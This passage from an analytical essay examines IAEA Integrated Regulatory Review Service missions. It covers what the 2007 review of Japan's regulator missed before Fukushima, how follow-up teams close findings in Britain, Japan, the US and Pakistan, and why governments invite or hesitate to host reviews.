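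The count also depends on how a team divides and labels problems. The Romanian team made one recommendation that the government assign clear roles to CNCAN and the health ministry, and a separate one that it provide for coordination between them. The distinction between recommendations and suggestions is also less strict in practice than in the IAEA's rules. The Romanian team found CNCAN's dose records inadequate to meet its obligation to maintain them, and cited a clause of GSR Part 1 under which the regulator "shall" provide for such records. The team made this a suggestion, though it looks like a recommendation by the IAEA's definition.

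Candour can also increase the number of findings. CNCAN told the team that underfunding had harmed its training, that it had no clear arrangements for maintaining its digital records, and that it might lose its vacant posts under the austerity law. A regulator that hid such problems might have received fewer findings. If ministers or newspapers ranked countries by number of findings, they would reward the regulators that disclosed least, and later teams would have poorer self-assessments to work with.

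### What a team can establish in two weeks

Missing staff and overlapping duties are about as easy to establish as the missing documents in the American review of 2010. A reviewer can compare a staff list with the number of posts, or read two laws that give the same task to two authorities. The host can check these facts and would find them hard to dispute. The government also learns fairly precisely what to do, even if it is as expensive as hiring seventy people.

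Teams have much weaker evidence on how well a regulator does its job. In its summary, the Romanian team called CNCAN a mature regulator that could independently fulfil its statutory obligations, but in the chapter on staffing it wrote that CNCAN had not yet acquired the competences and resources needed to fulfil them. The team explained that the dedication of CNCAN's staff gave it confidence that the core work was getting done. But CNCAN did not regularly assess how vacancies affected its performance, and the team warned that people could therefore underestimate the damage. A firmer answer would require checking a sample of CNCAN's safety reviews for mistakes that a fully staffed regulator would have caught.

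Reviewers also find it hard to judge whether a regulator stands up to industry. The team in China listed as a good practice the regulator's regular meetings with senior people from the industry, which it said gave everyone a common understanding of safety priorities. Such meetings can help a regulator get problems fixed early, but they can also make it reluctant to upset people it knows well. To tell which is happening, a reviewer would want to know how often the regulator gave way when the two sides disagreed about something expensive. The team watched the regulator at work at seven facilities, including one nuclear power plant, but it was unlikely to see such a dispute there, and managers on either side had little reason to mention one.

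Review teams are even less able to assess technical judgments about hazards, because they do not redo the calculations. A team could find that a regulator had a sound procedure for checking flood estimates even though the regulator had accepted a sea wall that was too low. This possibility makes the 2007 review of Japan's regulator particularly interesting, because it took place less than four years before the accident at Fukushima.

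## What did the 2007 review of Japan's regulator miss?

In June 2007 an IRRS team judged Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), to be "effectively independent" of the agency that planned the country's energy supply. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out the emergency power cooling its reactors. Three reactors overheated, explosions followed, and radioactive material spread beyond the site. A commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

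The team's findings are public in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), and several investigations of the accident later examined the same regulator. Readers can therefore compare what ten experienced regulators noticed in a week with what investigators found when they had more time and, in one case, legal powers.

### Six days with NISA

The president of the French regulator led the ten experts, who came from nine countries. They worked in Japan from 25 to 30 June, about half the usual length of a mission today. Japan had asked them to review only the regulation of nuclear power plants and to leave out radiation protection. The eight modules did not cover emergency preparedness either.

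A smaller team had spent four days in Tokyo in February, checking NISA's self-assessment and choosing twelve topics for discussion. In June the experts spent the first three days mostly in presentations and discussions. On Thursday four of them visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO power station on the other side of the country from Fukushima, while their colleagues interviewed officials and industry representatives in Tokyo. NISA received the draft report at lunchtime on Friday.

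The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and recorded 17 good practices. The executive summary highlights three "major findings", all favourable: Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, NISA played a major part in improving it, and work was under way on relations between NISA, the industry and others.

### A regulator inside the energy ministry

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was responsible for Japan's energy supply, including nuclear power. Its Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) planned that supply. NISA, the nuclear regulator, was a special agency attached to ANRE, and METI's minister signed the reactor licences.

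Two other bodies shared the regulator's work. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), under the Cabinet Office, repeated NISA's reviews of licence applications and wrote many of the guides that NISA used in those reviews. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) carried out some of the inspections. Much of this structure was recent. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the government created NISA in a general reorganisation in 2001 and strengthened the NSC after an accident at a fuel factory killed two workers in 1999. It added JNES in 2003, after the discovery that TEPCO had falsified safety records.

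The team found the responsibilities of these bodies "intertwined", and its first recommendation was to clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC. It concluded that NISA was effectively independent from ANRE, as GS-R-1 (the predecessor of GSR Part 1) required, and suggested only that the law could show this more clearly in future.

The team made no finding about NISA's independence from METI, which GS-R-1 equally required. NISA worked under METI's minister, and the team itself wrote that METI, as well as ANRE, promoted nuclear energy.

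### What the investigators concluded

The Diet commission had ten members and held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it described the relationship between NISA, the regulator, and TEPCO, the utility, as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control.

Some of the commission's strongest evidence concerned station blackout, a loss of power like the one that disabled Fukushima's cooling systems. NISA let the operators leave a blackout out of their planning, on the grounds that one was unlikely and that the plants had other safeguards. The agency then turned to the operators themselves for a written justification of this decision. The commission had to use its legal power to get the evidence, because NISA had not responded to several requests.

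The commission also found that after the NSC revised its earthquake guide in 2006, NISA asked operators to reassess the earthquake and tsunami hazards at their existing plants and report by 2009. TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports and decided internally to delay the final ones until 2016. NISA told TEPCO that it had a lot of work to do, but the company had done none of it on reactors 1 to 3 by March 2011.

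TEPCO argued that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. The commission rejected this, as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported. beSpacific's *Report* reproduces the passage in which the commission blamed the accident on organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of particular people.

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study to which about 180 experts contributed, gives more weight to NISA's weak powers and to widespread confidence in the design of Japanese plants. NISA lacked the necessary legal independence, could not issue binding regulations of its own, and had no legal basis for ordering operators to bring existing plants up to revised technical standards. Regulators and operators assumed that the plants were so well designed that a severe accident, which damages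 the reactor core, was practically impossible.

The history of the tsunami estimate fits this account. TEPCO's original licence assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres. After a voluntary study in 2002, TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres and added some protection, but the licensing documents stayed the same. According to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), the regulator never reviewed or approved the additional protection. The waves that reached the plant in 2011 were more than 14 metres high. Before then, further calculations had produced estimates much higher than 5.7 metres, but TEPCO took no interim measures and NISA did not require it to act promptly, according to a summary of the 2015 study by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers.

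A visiting team would have had little chance of uncovering collusion of the kind the Diet commission described. But it could have spotted a missing legal power by reading the statutes, and the shared belief that Japanese plants were safe enough was no secret. The 2007 team wrote in its report that Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond those a plant was designed for, because "Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe".

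### Did the team mistake the law for practice?

The 2007 review's finding on independence suggests that it missed whether NISA was independent in practice. The team supported the finding with the minister's legal duty to put safety before promotion when the two conflict, and a METI strategic plan that followed this priority, both of which describe what ought to happen. The team gave no example of NISA ordering something expensive that METI or the power companies opposed and, as in Romania sixteen years later, it may not have asked for one.

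The reviewers discussed NISA's position within METI in February. In June, they held a session on institutional matters on the Monday afternoon and interviewed ANRE on the Thursday. But the people explaining NISA's position were mostly its own senior managers, many of whom could expect to work elsewhere in METI later. They had little reason to tell foreigners, in front of colleagues, that the ministry put pressure on them.

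The team did look beyond the law in other areas. It learned that NISA's inspectors sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with an operator for access outside the official inspection periods. It knew that operators had covered up incidents. It noticed that the authorities had usually taken no countermeasures after events abroad, or after domestic events that attracted little public attention.

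The team's observations suggested that the industry had not captured NISA. NISA seemed to "direct and overrule" operators rather than listen to them, and made many detailed decisions. The team therefore advised NISA, as a high priority, to build frank but formal relations with the industry, based on mutual understanding and respect. It also praised a programme that included regular meetings between NISA's head and the presidents of the power companies. Five years later, the Diet commission called the relationship between regulators and operators "cozy".

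Both descriptions may be right. NISA had detailed legal powers over matters such as equipment tests, and could be overbearing in using them. But it depended on the operators' cooperation for expensive upgrades to old plants, and may have been much more accommodating about those. If so, reviewers who watched its daily work would mainly have seen a strict regulator.

Most surprisingly, the mission report does not mention that NISA had no legal basis for ordering upgrades to match revised standards. Excessive trust in the law cannot explain this omission, because the missing fact was about the law itself. A lawyer could have established it in 2007, and the February team had even asked NISA for a presentation on how it required or encouraged operators to improve existing plants.

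### Was the tsunami outside the review?

The scope Japan chose allowed the review team to examine tsunami risk. It covered the safety of all the country's power reactors, including those at Fukushima Daiichi, and its modules included licensing and safety assessment. Yet the word "tsunami" does not appear in the mission report. Japan left out the emergency preparedness module, which might have produced useful findings about evacuation or the chain of command but probably would not have drawn more attention to sea walls.

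The team's choice of standards is a more likely reason. The team listed eight IAEA documents as its main references. Nearly all of them cover how a regulator should organise and manage its work, and none is specifically about natural hazards or reactor design. The list also omits the IAEA's guide to periodic safety reviews, in which an operator re-examines a whole plant, usually every ten years. The guide recommends that these reviews reassess external hazards.

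Japanese operators carried out periodic safety reviews, but they did not reconsider the plant's design or its natural hazards, and they did not have to submit the results to NISA. The 2007 team noticed that NISA was not receiving the results and suggested that operators send it a summary of their conclusions. The team did not mention the failure to reconsider natural hazards, and wrote that all important safety elements received regular attention. The 2015 study found that reviews in line with the IAEA guide would have given TEPCO and NISA a formal occasion to reconsider the tsunami estimate.

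The team also overlooked a gap in the risk calculations. Its list of good practices included Japan's development of data and models for probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often failures would damage a reactor core. The IAEA's later study found that the assessments behind Japan's policy on severe accidents counted only causes inside the plant, such as broken equipment and human error. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, so their results were too optimistic. A reviewer could have discovered this without checking any calculations, by asking which causes the estimates included.

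The February team came closest to the subject when it asked what NISA did about upgrades when a safety standard changed, and gave the revised earthquake guide as an example. TEPCO later delayed the reassessment under that guide. The final report mentions the guide only as an example of NISA's use of risk information. It does not say when operators had to finish the reassessment, or what NISA could do if they were late.

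Defenders of the service can fairly reply that an institutional review is not designed to find a wrong tsunami estimate. Checking the figure for a single plant takes specialists in earthquakes and waves, and the ten reviewers were assessing a regulator responsible for more than fifty reactors. The IAEA offers separate reviews of natural hazards for this purpose. TEPCO also made its own trial calculation of a wave of about 15 metres only in 2008, after the team had left.

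The reply is a reasonable defence of the team's not knowing that 5.7 metres was too low, but it is less convincing about NISA's role. A team of regulators could reasonably have asked who checked an operator's new hazard estimate and whether NISA could make the operator act on it. In 2007, the honest answers would have been that NISA had not approved the additional protection at Fukushima Daiichi and that its power to order more was doubtful.

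### Advice without follow-up

The team did identify several weaknesses that investigators later criticised. The table compares its advice with the situation at the time of the accident, as the IAEA described it in 2011 and 2015.

| Advice in 2007 | Kind of finding | Situation in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC | Recommendation | Roles still in need of clarification |
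| Give inspectors authority to inspect at any time | Recommendation | Law still limited inspections to certain periods |
| Put NISA's management system into practice | Recommendation | NISA had not done so effectively |
| Make it possible to change inspections without changing the law | Suggestion | Some flexibility since January 2009, but the law still set types and frequency |
| Develop a systematic approach to severe accidents | Suggestion | No effective action |
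| Have operators report the results of periodic safety reviews | Suggestion | Operators still did not have to submit them |
| Show NISA's independence more clearly in the law | Suggestion | NISA still subordinate to METI's minister |

The best-known complaint about Japan's lack of response to the review concerns inspections. In January 2016, during the next IRRS mission to Japan, the Associated Press (2016) quoted Masakazu Shima, an official of the regulator that had replaced NISA, as saying that the IAEA had raised the inspection problem in 2007 but Japan never took action. This is slightly too harsh, since a ministerial order made inspections more flexible in 2009. But he was right about the central recommendation, because inspectors still could not inspect whenever they wanted.

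The wording of the advice made it easy to neglect. Nine of the ten recommendations were addressed to NISA, and the other, about NISA and the NSC, named no responsible party. None was addressed to METI, the cabinet or the Diet, even though the law restricted inspectors' access and NISA could not change it. Today's rule that a recommendation must name a responsible party would help only if the review team named the right one.

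The team also gave its most relevant advice little prominence. It listed five subjects for high priority: the roles of NISA and the NSC, human and organisational factors, staffing, relations with industry, and the management system. Severe accidents and NISA's legal independence were not among them. On severe accidents, the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, which implies that NISA was already on the right track. NISA could have followed that suggestion by starting a research programme, without changing anything at a power station.

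Staff changes probably made matters worse. Morimoto and Sawada (2021) list the agency's directors general in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011. Kenkichi Hirose, the director general who received the team, had been replaced by July 2007, a month after the mission and five months before the IAEA issued the final report, and the post changed hands again in 2009. Most NISA staff also had to change jobs every two or three years, a practice the team had suggested reconsidering. By 2011, few of the people who had discussed the findings with the reviewers can still have been responsible for acting on them.

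Morimoto and Sawada also point out that the review was limited in scope and that, when they wrote, the Japanese government had still not requested a follow-up. After the accident, the IAEA's fact-finding team called for one. A follow-up mission in 2009 or 2010 would have shown how little had changed, and if Japan had published the report, members of the Diet could have asked why. But the tsunami came three years and eight months after the review, so even a country following the IAEA's current four-year timetable might not have had its follow-up by then.

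The fact-finding team added that the 2007 mission had "already highlighted" the question of NISA's independence. This gives the IAEA's own review service too much credit. The 2007 team raised the subject, but it told Japan that NISA was independent enough and that only the wording of the law needed attention, so the government was not ignoring a warning if it took no action on independence afterwards.

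Japan responded faster to an emergency. In July 2007, a strong earthquake hit the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant less than three weeks after the reviewers visited it. TEPCO then fitted all its reactors with connections that let portable pumps inject cooling water. These connections proved essential for getting water back into the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, although the staff had not trained enough to use them in time.

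### Could a better review have prevented the accident?

To prevent the Fukushima accident, a better review would have had to set off a long series of decisions. The team would have had to tell Japan plainly that NISA was too close to METI and could not order upgrades. The government would have had to accept this and change the law, despite likely opposition from the power companies. NISA would then have had to press TEPCO to prepare for tsunamis, and TEPCO would have had to finish that work at Fukushima by March 2011. Each step was possible, but Japan had shown little sign of moving that fast without an accident to prompt it.

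Morimoto and Sawada hold NISA mainly responsible for the accident, but they doubt that a firm official position on tsunamis would necessarily have accounted for a wave as large as the one in 2011. They also think a formal requirement to prepare for long blackouts might not have prevented the accident, though it could have helped the operators respond.

Hindsight also makes the 2007 team look more careless than it was. Investigators in 2012 and 2015 knew which of NISA's many weaknesses had mattered, but the team had to choose among them without that knowledge. The IAEA's accident study warns its readers about this bias. It is fairer to criticise the team for approving NISA's independence on little evidence, and for failing to mention the powers NISA lacked, than for not predicting the flood.

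If a stronger review could have made a difference, it would most likely have done so by improving preparation for severe accidents. A power company can prepare for a long loss of power without knowing how high the next tsunami will be. It needs portable pumps, spare power supplies and staff who have practised using them in the dark, and it can arrange most of this within a few years. The review team had noticed that Japan left such measures to the operators' discretion. If the team had recommended making them compulsory and the government had done so by 2009, the tsunami would still have flooded the plant, but staff would have had a better chance of limiting the damage to the reactors.

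## Do regulators act on the findings?

Japan took little action on its 2007 report and never invited a team back to check. The IAEA relies mainly on such follow-up missions to find out what hosts have done. After other reviews in Britain, the United States, Japan and Pakistan, follow-up teams closed between 67 and 95 per cent of the findings. But a team can close a finding when the host has only a draft or a plan, so these figures overstate how much had changed.

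### The return visit

A follow-up team decides whether the host has dealt with each recommendation and suggestion from the first mission. The host prepares its own account beforehand, with supporting documents. The follow-up team sent to the United States in 2014 had five experts, compared with 20 on the first mission in 2010, according to Gavrilas. Latvia's 2024 follow-up team also had five, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Japan's 2020 follow-up team had 12, and the government had asked it to review the transport of radioactive material as well.

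The British follow-up lasted from 23 to 29 January 2024. Seven foreign experts, who had received the British documents in November, met staff from about fifteen departments and agencies at an office near Liverpool. The programme in the IAEA's report allowed about two days for interviews before the reviewers started writing, and it included no visits to hospitals, factories or power stations. Reviewers working in this way can confirm that a regulator has written a new inspection guide and judge its quality, but they can't see whether inspectors use it.

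The IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, an older information sheet, lists a "required" follow-up 18 to 24 months after the mission. The agency now advises holding it within four years, and many hosts take at least that long. Japan and Britain waited about four years. Latvia waited five, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024), and Pakistan waited eight. Gavrilas also described the follow-up as a requirement, but the IAEA cannot enforce it.

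If the host has done what the first team asked, the follow-up team closes the finding. If the work is unfinished but the team trusts the host to complete it, the team can close the finding on the basis of "progress made and confidence in effective completion". Otherwise the finding stays open. A team can also close a finding and write a new one in its place, usually because the host has solved only part of the problem.

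Closing a finding on confidence that the work will be finished is sometimes common sense. The 2019 team had suggested that Britain formally notify the IAEA of its commitment to some guidance on disused radiation sources. By January 2024 the letter was waiting for the Foreign Secretary's signature, and the follow-up team closed the suggestion. The team was more generous to the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. It closed a recommendation on the agency's older guidance documents when the agency had reviewed 99 of 193 and expected to finish by the end of 2026. The next outside check on such promises is normally another full mission, which may be many years away.

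### Britain's 43 findings

The team that visited Britain in October 2019 made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. The 2024 team closed 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions, and added four recommendations and two suggestions. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* described the 29 closed findings as "successfully addressed".

The full report shows that the team closed only 17 of the original 43 recommendations, or 40 per cent, with no work outstanding. Of the other 12 among the 29, it closed ten on confidence that the regulator would finish the work, replaced one entirely with a new finding, and replaced another in part.

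Some of the completed work was substantial. In 2019, British employers could get consent to use high-risk radiation sources without sending the regulator a safety assessment. Since October 2023 they have had to submit one, and inspectors visit before the regulator grants consent. Employers with an older consent must apply again, and the regulators expect it to take five years to work through these applications. The Care Quality Commission, which checks the safety of medical radiation in England, increased its specialist staff from six to ten and had filled every post by August 2023.

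The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most other workplaces that use radiation, had much less success. The 2019 team told it to employ more radiation inspectors. Its managers approved funding for nine specialists, up from five, and it ran six recruitment campaigns, but in January 2024 it still had five, two of them in training. HSE estimated that it paid about 25 per cent less than industry and other regulators, whereas the Care Quality Commission had recruited easily because its salaries were competitive.

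The follow-up team left this recommendation open and added a new one asking the British government to make competitive salaries possible. HSE needed ministers' approval to change its pay, and its case was awaiting a minister's decision during the visit. The 2019 team had therefore given part of the job to an organisation that could not do it alone, much as the 2007 team in Japan had told the regulator to fix problems that needed a change in the law. The follow-up team corrected the mistake four years later.

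Staff shortages also help explain other open findings. Wales had not developed a programme that set how often to inspect medical radiation, and its health inspectorate could carry out only eight such inspections a year. Scotland had written a programme but did not plan to use it until April 2025. HSE and its counterpart in Northern Ireland had no programme that set how often to inspect radiation sources.

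Some findings stay open because the regulator has a reason to wait or disagrees with the advice. The Environment Agency had delayed a review of when slightly radioactive material can leave regulatory control, partly because the IAEA was revising its own guidance on the subject. HSE disagreed with some of the advice. It decided against approving more of the services that calibrate radiation instruments, because it thought this was not a regulator's job. It also decided against collecting workers' dose records more often, because of the burden on those who supply them. Both pieces of advice were suggestions, which a host may reasonably reject after considering them, but the follow-up team still left them open.

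Some closed findings are more worrying than these open ones. In 2019 the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) had no staffing plan for its radioactive substances unit, which was 35 per cent understaffed. The review team recommended that SEPA write one, along with a training plan and a description of the skills each post required. By 2024 SEPA had described the skills and listed suitable courses, but it still had no staffing plan, and the equivalent of ten of its 31 full-time posts was vacant. It had cut back its work and thought it could continue this way for a few years at most. The team closed the recommendation on confidence, even though it knew the problem remained, since it then asked the Scottish Government to make better pay possible.

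Another recommendation was for a single statement of national safety policy. The government published one in a booklet, and the team closed the recommendation. The booklet stated that all British regulators had sufficient money and staff, but the team disagreed and recommended that the government provide enough of both.

In two recommendations on nuclear emergencies, the IAEA asked the government to explain how British arrangements met the agency's requirements and to fill any gaps. One concerned the measurements that should trigger emergency action. The government explained its system and changed nothing, which satisfied the team. The other concerned the zones around a plant where authorities prepare to protect people. The team was not convinced, because it thought the British approach might delay protection against very high doses in the most severe accidents. It still closed the recommendation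 and replaced it with a suggestion, which puts less pressure on the government.

Fourteen findings stayed open, but the appendix meant to list them contains only twelve. One of the two missing findings is a suggestion that the government consider licensing radiotherapy facilities.

### Comparing closure rates

| Host | First mission | Follow-up | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed | Share of all findings closed |
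|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 2024 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 | 67% |
| Japan | 2016 | 2020 | 10 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 85% |
| United States | 2010 | 2014 | 1 of 2 | 19 of 20 | 91% |
| Pakistan | 2014 | 2022 | 13 of 13 | 29 of 31 | 95% |

Closure rates are a poor basis for comparing the American regulator, the NRC, with the British authorities. The NRC had closed 20 of 22 findings and the British 29 of 43, but when only recommendations are counted, the NRC had completed half and the British 79 per cent. The NRC had only two recommendations, so one set of unfinished process maps halved its rate. HSE's missing inspectors were a much bigger problem than those maps, yet each counts as one open recommendation.

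The rates also exclude any work done after the visit. In April 2016 the United States sent the IAEA what it called its final update on the two missions. The NRC finished the process maps more than two years later, in June 2018, and the document recording this is not public. If the NRC is right about its own work and the last suggestion is also complete, the American rate is now 100 per cent, but no follow-up team has confirmed this.

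The host country also influences the rate by choosing when to have its follow-up review. Britain requested its follow-up in May 2021 and received it in January 2024. A government that expected an embarrassing result could wait until it had addressed more of the findings, and its published rate would look the same as that of a country that had worked faster.

Pakistan has the highest rate in the table and took the longest. Six foreign experts and four IAEA staff visited in March 2022, eight years after the first mission. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, drawing on an IAEA press release, reported that they found the country had carried out all 13 recommendations and adequately addressed 29 of the 31 suggestions. They credited it with better regulations, stronger arrangements for inspection and licensing, and a modernised centre for coordinating radiation emergencies. The pandemic may explain part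 of the delay.

The team still saw challenges in decommissioning, spent fuel and radioactive waste disposal. It advised Pakistan to consider joining the international convention on these subjects and inviting a separate IAEA review of them. Pakistan had five operating power reactors and a sixth due to start that year, so the amount of spent fuel was bound to grow.

Pakistan's result is good evidence that a country does not have to be rich to work through a long list of findings. It does not show that Pakistan's regulator is better than Britain's, because the two countries started with different problems and Pakistan had almost twice as long to solve them. The press release reporting Pakistan's result also omits the number of findings the team closed on confidence that the work would be completed. If the share was similar to Britain's, Pakistan would have finished well under 42 tasks.

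### Japan's second attempt

In September 2012, eighteen months after the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). An IRRS team of 19 experts from 17 countries spent twelve days reviewing the new system in January 2016. According to the IAEA (2016), the team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency. The team also praised Japan for quickly building the lessons of the accident into its rules on natural hazards and severe accidents, two subjects the 2007 team had paid little or no attention to.

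Japan's inspection law was still too rigid to let inspectors work effectively, almost nine years after the earlier team had recommended that they be able to inspect at any time. The 2016 team asked "Japanese authorities" to amend the legislation, which was better than asking the regulator alone. It also advised the NRA to attract experienced staff and improve their skills through training, research and international cooperation. The government received the final report on 23 April. Two days later, *The final report for Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2016) announced that Japan would strengthen safety based on the recommendations.

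By the IAEA's follow-up mission in January 2020, Japan had addressed most of the findings from its earlier review. The government had amended the relevant legislation and given the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) more resources, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to Japan* (2020). The NRA had set up a new inspection programme that let its inspectors enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time. The review team closed 22 of the 26 findings, leaving open three recommendations and one suggestion. It encouraged the NRA to finish its management system and strengthen its oversight of workers' radiation protection.

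The team judged the new programme before it could see much of the programme in operation. Its leader, Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, listed the "effective implementation of the new inspection regime" among the remaining challenges (IAEA, 2020). The review's scope was again limited, leaving out medical facilities, emergency preparedness beyond the plants' boundaries, and current activities at the Fukushima Daiichi site.

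The 2020 team recognised the NRA's new programmes for training and qualifying staff, and encouraged the government to give the NRA enough resources to keep taking part in international work. In a policy discussion, the reviewers and the NRA noted that regulators in most countries can benefit from training courses run by licence holders. The team that visited Romania in 2023 treated heavy reliance on such courses as a weakness. The two positions are compatible if a regulator has enough training of its own and uses the industry's courses as a supplement, but Romania's regulator lacked the resources to do this.

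Jammal also urged the NRA to talk more with the nuclear industry and said that frequent communication does not compromise independence. That may be true of the NRA, but the claim is too general for a country where a parliamentary commission had recently blamed an accident on collusion.

Japan hosted a new mission from 26 January to 6 February 2026, ten years after the one in 2016. The Nuclear Regulation Authority received the report on 6 May and had published a page about it by 13 May. The timing was useful because a team could now ask for several years of inspection records as well as the text of the new rules.

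### How much did the review cause?

The Fukushima accident is the obvious explanation for Japan's reforms. It discredited the old regulator and made weak inspections politically difficult to defend. Similar advice before the accident had led to little change. Most of the new system, including the NRA itself, was in place before the 2016 team arrived.

The accident does not fully explain the change to the inspection law, though. Japan rewrote many of its safety rules in the years after 2011 but had still not fixed that law by January 2016. It did fix the law within four years of the team's recommendation. The review probably helped make the subject a higher priority for the government, and the prospect of a follow-up gave officials a reason to finish. The NRA may also have wanted the change already, since one of its officials complained publicly during the 2016 mission about the earlier inaction.

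The most useful evidence would be the date when Japanese officials started drafting the amendment. If they already had a draft when the IAEA team arrived, the review mainly helped them get it passed, and the IAEA deserves less of the credit than if they started afterwards.

The mission's influence is easier to trace in Britain. The documents that the British authorities gave the 2024 team included an HSE committee paper on implementing the mission's findings and a business case for carrying out the IAEA's recommendations on radiation protection. In the title of its consultation on a new consent process, HSE also presented the process as a way to deliver those recommendations. Officials sometimes cite an international body to justify something they already wanted, but the new requirement for safety assessments closely matches the 2019 team's recommendation, and that team had not recorded it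 as something the British already planned.

For 14 of the 43 findings, the 2019 team noted that the British authorities had already identified all or part of the problem in their self-assessment or action plan. The follow-up team closed 11 of those 14 (79 per cent), compared with 18 of the other 29 (62 per cent). The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is what one would expect if regulators act more readily on advice they already agree with. Some of the improvements would probably have happened without the foreign team's visit. The self-assessment may have contributed to those, since it required HSE and the other agencies to look for their own weaknesses before the team came.

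### From closed findings to safer regulation

A regulator can close findings without doing more of its basic work. HSE's annual number of radiation inspections stayed about the same after the 2019 mission, for both high-risk and lower-risk activities. This is unsurprising given the pandemic and the recruitment problems, but there was a good case for more inspections, because earlier ones had found a high rate of rule-breaking among users of high-risk sources. HSE hopes that the new safety assessments will improve users' behaviour and reduce the need for enforcement. This is plausible, but in January 2024 the system was three months old, and it was too early to tell.

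World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* describes an IAEA analysis of its reviews of nuclear power plants. Operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95 per cent of the issues by the follow-up, which usually comes 18 months later. A plant manager can often rewrite a procedure or buy equipment without asking anyone else, whereas a regulator may have to wait for a new law or a finance ministry's approval. The 95 per cent figure also combines finished and unfinished work, as the IRRS closure rates do, and does not measure how many accidents or equipment failures were avoided.

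To find out whether IRRS missions improve regulation, a researcher would need to measure regulators' work before and after a mission and compare it with the work of similar regulators that had not recently hosted one. Useful measures might include the number of overdue inspections, the share of specialist posts filled, and how long operators take to correct known violations. Serious nuclear accidents are far too rare to use as a measure, even over several decades. It is unclear whether anyone has done such a study.

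The comparison would be difficult because governments often choose when to host. A government that invites a team may already be planning to spend more on its regulator, so staffing could improve after the mission for reasons unrelated to the team's advice. EU countries would be the best place to start because they are legally required to host missions and have less freedom to choose when. A researcher could compare countries reviewed early in the cycle with those not yet reviewed.

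## Why do governments invite a review, and why do some hesitate?

Outside the European Union, a government can avoid an IRRS mission by not requesting one. Many request one anyway, and their regulators have been fairly open about the benefits they expect. Governments that hold back rarely explain why in public. The United States is an exception, because its regulator, the NRC, spent more than three years deciding whether to host a second mission and then published most of the paperwork.

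### What hosts hope to gain

Countries new to nuclear power have the most to learn from a review. Their regulators have never licensed or inspected a power reactor, and a mission is an inexpensive way to spend two weeks learning from people who have. Belarus hosted a mission in 2016, while it was still building its first nuclear power plant. It asked the team to cover extra subjects because it was a newcomer, according to an official of its regulator quoted in BelTA's *IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission to work in Belarus* (2021).

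An established regulator probably learns more from preparing for a review than from the review itself. Gavrilas, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the agency could use the self-assessment to train new staff and to teach existing staff about one another's work. Staff who have to explain in writing why they inspect a plant in a certain way also find out whether anyone still knows the reason.

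Regulators can also learn by lending reviewers to other countries' missions. The NRC does this regularly and often sends senior people, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reports that the team that reviewed China in 2025 included an American. Regulators that learn this way have less reason to host a review, although reviewing others doesn't show them their own faults.

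Some regulators invite a review to help them get money or new powers from their own government. They seldom say so openly, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive came close to doing so when it based a business case on the IAEA's recommendations on radiation protection. Gavrilas listed no such benefit for the NRC.

The ministry that requests a review may want something different from it than the regulator does. South Africa's Department of Energy requested the mission that the country's nuclear regulator hosted in December 2016, according to Engineering News' *South Africa's National Nuclear Regulator hosts international nuclear mission*. An energy ministry that wants more reactors might want foreign experts to endorse the existing system, while the regulator might want them to recommend hiring more inspectors.

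Officials openly cite public confidence as a reason to invite a review. David Wright, the NRC's chairman in 2025, wrote in *SECY-24-0076* (2025) that a mission would "strengthen public trust". The publicity does tend to be favorable. World Nuclear News opened its report on Jordan with the team's praise for a "well-established regulatory framework", and the IAEA (2022) began its announcement on Argentina with the regulator's "long-standing commitment" to nuclear safety. Both then mentioned improvements the teams wanted. A government can expect a good headline almost regardless of the findings, so the headline is weak evidence that the regulator deserves the public's trust.

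American commissioners also cared about their country's standing abroad. Christopher Hanson argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-24-0076* (2025) that a mission would show other governments how the United States regulates and raise confidence in its exports. He pointed out that European countries usually host a full-scope mission every ten years and that China was about to host one. Matthew Marzano also linked the NRC's reputation to reactor exports in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-24-0076*. The argument has some force, since a country buying an American reactor will be reassured by the NRC's approval of the design only if it respects the NRC.

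A favourable review can remain useful to a regulator for years. Most countries with reactors require periodic safety reviews of each plant, but the United States relies on continuous inspection and other programmes instead. In its 2026 national report, the NRC still defends this choice by citing the 2010 IRRS team's conclusion that the American approach meets the intent of such reviews.

### The American options

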